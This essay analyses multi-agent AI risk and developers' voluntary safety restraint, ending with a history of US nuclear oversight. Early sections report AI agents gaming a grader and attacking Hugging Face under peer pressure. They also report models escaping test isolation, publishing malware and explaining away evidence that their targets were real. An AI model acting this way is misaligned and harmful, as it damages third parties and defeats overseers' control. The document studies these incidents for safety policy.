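The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they believed that the automatic grader would also check their methods, so they looked for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check their methods, and the agents could have passed days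 earlier.

Having many agents seems to have made the group more capable. METR thinks it reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. This is some of the best real evidence that cooperation can help agents achieve more, as Crawley and Tanaka assume. But the agents also got in one another's way, and METR could not determine how much of their coordination helped.

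These agents' failures were correlated. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Many faced the same impossible exercises. They also influenced one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it, although some may have done so only briefly. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO". This looks rather like the conformity in the laboratory games, but these agents also had a practical reason to join, since all of them were trying to beat the same grader.

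Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the breach, quotes three agents that considered warning a human, but reports that METR found no evidence that any agent tried to. Most of the agents present joined in, which counts against the argument for having many AI systems so that the others will restrain one that goes wrong. However, nearly all of them were copies of one model, so the incident does not rule out that a mixture of models would do better.

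The breach is a poor guide to how agents behave in finished products because OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later repeated similar tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, which is relevant to whether voluntary restraint works.

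METR's account has its own weaknesses. METR asked AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

A single incident cannot show what would have happened with fewer agents. Starting tens of thousands at once made it more likely that one would leave a message and that others would find it. However, OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used an exceptional amount of reasoning. A hundred agents with the same total compute might have done as much damage, or might never have found one another.

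### Four incidents with one agent at a time

A single agent can also do this kind of damage. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
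- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target, and did so in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet they had reached was real, and that they pursued the task recklessly. Mythos 5 was the worst case. When Anthropic replayed parts of its run with increasingly strong hints that the systems were real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the models had worked with other agents or tried to hide their actions.

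Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found only these seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Most of those transcripts gave a model little opportunity to attack anyone. An earlier search covered 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

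The simple formula for independent systems assumes that every system has the same chance of failure, p. In Anthropic's figures, p varies by a factor of tens of millions, largely depending on the agent's task. A million more agents that book restaurants might therefore add less risk than one agent that has been told to break into a computer and is separated from the internet by a faulty barrier. The number of agents in use is a poor measure of risk unless their tasks and permissions are also recorded.

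The four Opus 4.7 runs are also a small example of common-cause failure. Separate copies of the same model, given the same exercise, attacked the same company, so the four runs did not give Anthropic four independent chances to get a safe result.

### Choosing a model and counting its copies

Changing the model accounted for the entire difference between 80% and 30% in Anthropic's simulation. In the consultancies that Shen and colleagues tested, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 cut the ethics penalty for working in a team from 0.48 to less than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding agents to a team made little difference.

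If runs of Anthropic's simulation are independent, a single run of Mythos 5 is about as likely to include at least one severely harmful action as four or five runs of one of the newer models taken together. For a company with only a few agents, the choice of model could therefore matter as much as the number of copies. Anthropic built all three models, so the developer's name is not a reliable guide to a model's risk.

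When there are many agents, the choice of model affects how often harmful actions occur. Across 1,000 such runs, at least one harmful action is practically certain with any of the three models, but at these rates a newer model would take harmful action in about 300 runs and Mythos 5 in about 800.

These rates come from a simulation of one unusually bad incident, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on real systems. Even so, the results suggest that a buyer or regulator could prevent some misalignment by avoiding the worst models, without limiting the number of agents.

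### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet compared small and large groups of real agents on a task where they could do serious harm. The naming game included very large groups, but only simulated ones with nothing at stake. Shen and colleagues' consultancies had realistic temptations but at most 16 agents. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of real agents and caused real damage, but there was no smaller group for comparison.

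A better experiment would give agents a mixture of possible and impossible exercises on a sealed copy of a computer network. Researchers would run it with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, several times at each size. Half of the groups would have a shared message board, and agents in the other half could not communicate. If the groups with a board did more harm than groups of the same size without one, communication would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need to give some small groups as much total computing as the large ones, to separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more computing.

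Researchers would then repeat the experiment with several models, and with product safeguards switched on and off. The results would help them estimate the share of failures with a common cause and the gains from cooperation. Until then, the evidence that agents become more dangerous in groups is stronger than the evidence about how quickly the danger grows with their number.

Such an experiment would be expensive. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits just to analyse the transcripts of the Hugging Face breach. The experiment could also be dangerous, since that breach began as a test in an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated.

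METR could not question the research model behind most of the breach because OpenAI had restricted access to it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce what they did. Developers could grant that access voluntarily, but none is currently required to.

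## Whether developers' voluntary restraint holds

Outside investigators need a developer's permission to rerun its unreleased model, and most other safety measures also depend on the developer's consent. Premise 2 is true in law, but restraint could still work if companies kept their promises even when doing so was expensive, and if their rivals did the same. Theorists have given good reasons to doubt this, and the companies' conduct since 2023 offers a way to check those doubts.

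### A race to cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

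A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much a team minds a rival winning. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and minds a rival's success as much as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are five teams, e is 1 and µ is 2, so that the largest possible gap in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. No team knows how skilled any team is, even itself, so each has a one-in-five chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ µ, or 0.005. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains 0.005 × s. But it also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the fifth of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.002. Cutting safety pays until the two are equal, which happens when s is 0.4. The chance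 of disaster is then 60%. The general formula is:

s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With only two teams, s is 1 and the race is safe. The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, all with µ at 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 9 | 1 | 78% | 80% | 80% |
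| 9 | 0.5 | 56% | 64% | 62% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when every team knows where it stands, because the leader then keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. If e is 1 and its lead is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. AI developers are probably closest to this case, because they publish their models' benchmark scores and watch one another's closely.

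More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters far more than corner-cutting. With µ at 10, e at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own skill, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 0.75% to 0.04%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

The model explains how competition can reduce safety even when every team judges the danger correctly, whereas in the unilateralist's curse the harm comes from somebody's mistake. The model's percentages are not forecasts, because it has a single prize and a single round, with no customers, courts or reputations, and no real company would knowingly accept a 60% chance of disaster.

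People seem to respond to competition in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a risk to the player that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all influenced the unsafe choices, which attitudes to risk alone did not explain.

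*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is rational. It argues that a developer or country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too, and that haste increases the danger to everyone, including the winner. If so, a company that slowed down might lead its rivals to slow down too. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 provide some evidence on whether this happens.

### Promises with penalties

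Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, 2021) are more optimistic about promises under certain conditions. They start with a race between two teams in which unsafe development is faster but may end in a disaster where the unsafe team loses everything.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Getting there sooner raises the prize's value to 150, and two teams that finish together share it. Leaving out the small income that teams earn along the way, a team can expect:

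| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

At this speed, when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, a team earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both were safe. Above that range, self-interest is enough to keep teams safe. Below it, the two teams together do better by taking the risk.

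A regulator that punished all unsafe work could solve the problem in the middle range of risk, but it would also stop work in the lower range that benefits both teams. To avoid this, it would have to know the true risk in advance. In Han and colleagues' model, teams choose whether to promise safety. If both promise, a team that breaks its word can be punished by the other team or an outside institution. A team that refuses to promise is never punished, but it cannot exploit the others' caution, because they are not careful when competing with it. In the simulations, this arrangement produced more safety than punishment alone in the middle range, without suppressing useful risks in the lower one.

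This works only under conditions that AI developers mostly do not meet:

- **The penalty has to hurt.** In the main simulations it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe team. When punishment costs the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams promise safety and then ignore it.
- **Somebody has to notice the breach.** The model assumes that the other team does.
- **The disaster has to hurt only the team that caused it.** *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the underlying race, describes the risk as personal to the unsafe player.

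The last condition is the least realistic. A one-in-three chance of disaster may be a good bet for two companies but a terrible one for everyone else. So the model gives little support to pledges without penalties, such as the ones companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The model fits a body like FINRA better, because brokers choose to enter the business but must then follow its rules.

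In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this harm to others central to his account and compares a developer's incentives to a polluter's. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer may think that if it waits, someone less careful will go first.

However, Carlsmith also argues that a system that ignores its instructions is not very useful. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to fix misbehaviour that customers can see. They have much less reason to look for misbehaviour that appears only in rare circumstances or that a model hides until it has more power.

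### What became of the 2023 and 2024 pledges

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, based on what they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 25, the average was about 16, and Apple scored 4.

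The companies did worst on securing their model weights against theft, a protection that is expensive and hard for outsiders to check. On the three questions about it, the 16 companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points, and 11 of them earned none.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security might sensibly keep the details secret. Some signatories also built few models of their own. The study is therefore a better measure of openness than of conduct. Nor does a high score show that the commitments changed a company's behavior, since a company that tested its models in 2024 might have done so without any promise. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and came with no way to monitor them.

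Companies made more demanding promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, and four joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026. Even if all 12 were signatories, at least eight of the 20 signatories were about a year late. Some of the late companies were not at the frontier, so their lateness may not have mattered much. Google's conduct did matter. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. In August 2025, *TIME* reported that 60 British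 parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, while Google maintained that it was honouring them.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's highest overall grade for an AI company was a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute chooses its own criteria, so the exact grades deserve some caution. But a year later it reported that companies had weakened their commitments, and this can be seen in the companies' own documents.

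### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework in April 2025. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

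Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, changed more, partly because it had begun with a firmer promise. In 2023 the company implied that it would stop training or deploying a model if it could not keep the risk acceptable. There was always an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through three versions:

1. The first, in 2023, applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe.
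2. The second, in 2024, applied if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.
3. The third, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause, so it no longer needed an exception.

Anthropic made a smaller but similar change in May 2025, when it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers in question did not require this protection. Eight days later, it announced that it had put the standard into effect for a new model.

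Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the third version on the grounds that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The race models use similar reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before any rival had tested it.

The policy still contains promises to delay, but only for AI that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. The promises apply only when Anthropic has a clear lead or has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models are being careful. They do not cover a close race against a careless rival, where Armstrong and colleagues would expect the least safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it has not committed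 to doing so.

Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a costly pause. The company also kept its existing protections and agreed to publish regular reports on overall risk. Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

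Some outsiders felt misled. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the new version, accepted that people had easily come to see the old policy as binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that it was binding. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. Two of the people best placed to exercise restraint therefore largely accept premise 2.

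The law has begun to give these documents some force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a guide to how its practices fit the new requirements in California and Europe. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so breaking one can now lead to a fine. The fine is a small version of the penalty required in Han and colleagues' model. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, and a company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains the change.

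### OpenAI's pauses

Despite this record of weaker promises, developers did stop or slow down on several occasions in 2026. The first followed the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

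On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it slowed the model's development. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier developer has agreed to slow one of its own models because of cyber risks. The announcement also counts against the fear that companies will avoid admitting that they have reached a threshold, because OpenAI disclosed the possibility before it was sure and accepted slower development.

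OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic saw no need to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days earlier Anthropic had published a 186-page report concluding that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards described there. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but the episode does not support the hope that one company's pause will slow the others.

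The pause was also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that work on products and other research continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August. By then it had decided that Astra met the critical threshold but its safeguards were good enough for release. It initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. By the end of the month it had announced that dots would run on Astra.

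In late September OpenAI paused training again. An internal research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company expected to need to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Training resumed without internet access on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. During the pause, OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

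It would be unfair to dismiss all this as publicity, because OpenAI was under commercial pressure when it made the first pause. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu Xiaojie (2026) cites accounts that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue had reached $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed. A company in that position has more to lose from a delay than one with a comfortable lead.

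But other motives favoured a pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if there had been no pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. With its June order against Anthropic, the government had shown that it would block models that alarmed it. Liu also reports that online commenters suspected a "safety pause" could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Nothing suggests that this happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause.

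### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask any single company to stop.

The signatories work at the companies whose restraint is in question, and they thought government help was necessary. This is good evidence that many insiders do not expect voluntary restraint to be enough, although people who sign such letters are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. By August, according to Axios, the frontier companies had all adopted the milder word "pacing". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took it to mean giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because it has to. Under that definition, a company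 could still decide two weeks was enough.

### Three dismissals

Voluntary restraint also depends on employees willing to tell managers, and sometimes outsiders, that something is wrong. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

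OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that the way the company had communicated about the dismissals might have discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

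Both accounts could be partly right. A company has legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that an attacker could use, and an employee can raise a sound concern in a way that breaks a reasonable rule. Deciding between them would require seeing the messages and the policies, and knowing whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety.

OpenAI did not cut off METR's access. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Wallstreetcn. The dismissals could still do harm, even if they were justified. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and evaluators who rely on a company's goodwill need its staff to speak freely.

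### Cheap restraint and costly restraint

The cases look less contradictory when set beside what each one cost:

| Restraint | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Testing and reporting under the 2023 pledges | Mostly staff time, on work that companies had other reasons to do |
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks of some training, more for the largest run, and extra computing for monitoring |
| OpenAI's second pause | Perhaps a week of work on its most capable models |
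| Scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra | The intended successor to its main model, though one that customers would have had good reason to dislike |
| Anthropic's delay in November | At least six weeks on its next model |
| Anthropic's original promise to pause | Possibly its place at the frontier, if it had ever kept the promise |

Developers have accepted costs in the millions of dollars and delays of weeks. Fortune cited estimates that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face breach cost $4 million to $15 million. The higher figure is about five hours of the company's revenue. According to Liu, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the August pause would affect more distant ones. If Amodei is right that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, a delay of a few weeks is uncomfortable but probably wouldn't make a company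 lose its place.

No frontier developer is known to have held back for long enough to lose its position to a rival. Anthropic made the one written promise that might have required this, then withdrew it. The evidence therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that restraint has held when it was brief or required little sacrifice. Nobody has tested restraint that was both long and demanding. The short pauses also did not spread. Anthropic did not join OpenAI's in August, and its own delay in November came more than three months after OpenAI's first.

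A better record of voluntary restraint would start with the thresholds each developer wrote down before training a model. It would then give the date the model reached a threshold, what the company stopped and for how long, and what its rivals released in the meantime. An outside evaluator would have to confirm the reason for each pause. The record would also need to include the times safety staff asked for a delay and managers refused, because companies announce their pauses but have little reason to announce these refusals.

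The most informative entries would come from companies that were behind. If two or three developers stayed paused for several months without government threats while a careless rival took their customers, premise 2 would matter much less. If companies instead kept loosening their thresholds shortly before reaching them, even many two-week pauses would not be reassuring.

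## How nuclear power came under outside oversight and what that achieved

American nuclear power began under government control, whereas AI companies built frontier models before any government had rules for them. In 1946 Congress made atomic energy a virtual government monopoly, largely to protect weapons secrets, and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. No company could operate a commercial reactor, so nobody had to ask whether companies would restrain themselves.

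### An agency with conflicting jobs

In 1954, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies build reactors under licence. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute this mostly to the Cold War. The United States had no urgent need for the electricity, but officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would win a "nuclear power race". Under the Act, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to develop weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards at the same time.

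Walker and Wellock, who wrote as historians at the agency that later replaced the AEC, think these duties proved incompatible. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby called "unnecessary regulation" the great hazard. The next year the AEC allowed a group of utilities to build an experimental breeder reactor near Detroit, although its own panel of safety experts had reservations. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

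Then the number of reactors grew faster than the agency. Manufacturers sold four in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much to do. Companies were also designing 1,000-megawatt reactors when they had operated none above about 200 megawatts.

Engineers trusted the containment building of a small reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted, but they could not be sure it would in a large one. Safety in large reactors therefore came to depend on emergency cooling water reaching the fuel. Researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling in 1970 and 1971 on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the water ran out through the break that had caused the leak.

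The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was only a warning. But the AEC, under pressure to license plants faster, tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The news came out anyway and confirmed what critics had been saying about the agency's loyalties. Hearings on emergency cooling then lasted 135 days and exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts.

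By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission so that one agency would promote it and another would regulate it, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After the 1973 oil embargo, supporters also hoped that a separate regulator would issue licences more quickly. Congress gave licensing to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. It gave energy research to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

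### A stuck valve at Three Mile Island

Independent regulation did not prevent the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which Walker's *Three Mile Island* calls the most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the control panel did not make this clear. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut it to a trickle, and about half of the core melted.

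The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of iodine-131 escaped out of the 66 million curies in the reactor. Studies over two decades found no rise in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. But about 144,000 people left their homes, and for the first time a survey found that more Americans opposed building new reactors than supported it.

Regulators had prepared mainly for a large pipe breaking, but the Three Mile Island accident began with a minor fault that people made much worse. Similar faults had already occurred at other plants, and no one had passed on the lesson. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time.

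President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician, to investigate the accident. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for strict government standards but warned that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". It also wanted the industry to set and police its own standards. The chapter on the regulator, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that the agency had no integrated system for assuring safety and recommended putting a single administrator in charge. Carter and Congress strengthened the chairman's powers but kept the five commissioners.

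The NRC tightened the training and testing of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every site, and opened an office to study faults from all plants. These changes were significant because the agency had previously believed, according to an American Nuclear Society article, that it should regulate plants and not people, since intrusive oversight might make operators feel less responsible for safety.

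### Grades in a private room

The nuclear utilities responded in December 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US commission report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, examines INPO as a possible model for oil companies. When the chapter was written, INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, which the utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned.

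Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspects each site. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest work at other companies' plants and join for that one inspection. They analyse the plant's data for two weeks, then spend two weeks on site reviewing maintenance, engineering and training, and watching operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5.

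Once a year, INPO's president takes the utilities' chief executives, 26 of them in 2010, into a private room and reads out every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulates only the plants with a 1. About 40% of sites get a 1, and 10% to 15% get a 3 or a 4. A plant that gets a 5 has to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

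Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The Price-Anderson Act deals with harm to the public, but the utilities insure their own plants through a mutual company, which looks at INPO's grades and charges well-run sites less. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight and would risk losing its coverage.

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of the industry, explains why proud and independent companies tolerated outside oversight. Officials told Rees that before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility had behaved like an "independent barony". Afterwards, utility executives understood that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Each company's future therefore depended on the worst operator, so they all had a reason to watch it.

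Rees also credits the regulator, because INPO's criticism carried more weight when the NRC could close a plant. The clearest case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO reported serious problems from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and several stern letters, but for more than two years the owner did too little. It took an NRC order to shut the plant down, in 1987. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it, which helped to remove several of the company's leaders.

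INPO's secrecy is a weakness. It shows its full assessments only to the utility's chief executive and site managers, although it warns the NRC about serious problems. INPO can also miss problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, pointed out that INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that breaks the government's rules must already have fallen below INPO's (Lochbaum 2008). By that reasoning, INPO failed at Davis-Besse before the NRC did.

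*Changing Business as Usual* concludes that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. It contrasts INPO with a voluntary 2004 programme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices.

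### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, switched off safety systems for a test and lost control of the reactor, which exploded. The reactor had no containment building. The Soviet government announced the accident only after radiation set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden two days later. Walker and Wellock report that levels of iodine-131 around Three Mile Island were three times as high after Chernobyl as after the plant's own accident.

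Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had agreed on two treaties, one requiring them to report accidents that might affect other countries and another on emergency help. In 1989 plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which extended INPO's peer inspections to the rest of the world. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires each member to keep its regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. Members also write regular reports on their own safety, which other governments can question. The latest American report is the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

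None of these arrangements lets an outsider close a reactor, and the convention has no penalties. When a tsunami struck in 2011 and three reactors at Fukushima melted down, Japan had already joined the convention and the plant's owner belonged to the operators' association. Japan's nuclear regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance, with serious safety problems persisting despite formal compliance. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed stricter binding rules on plant safety, but in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

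The international bodies have spread information and probably raised standards at some poor plants. Their record gives little reason to hope that peer review between governments could restrain a country that has decided to ignore a problem.

### Four hundred reactors and one accident in 25 years

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made an argument much like premise 1 long before Chernobyl. In "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", a 1972 article in *Science*, he called nuclear power a Faustian bargain. Society would get an almost inexhaustible source of energy, but in return it would need a "vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that it was not used to. Weinberg (1986) later wrote in *Reflections on Chernobyl* that society would probably avoid an accident while there were few reactors, but that an accident became more likely as the number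 grew.

Engineers express this in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year:

expected accidents per year = number of reactors × accidents per reactor-year

With 400 reactors and one core-damage accident in every 10,000 reactor-years, the result is 0.04 a year, or one accident every 25 years on average. The table gives the average time between accidents for other fleets:

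| Reactors | One accident per 10,000 reactor-years | One accident per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 400 | 25 years | 250 years |
| 5,000 | 2 years | 20 years |

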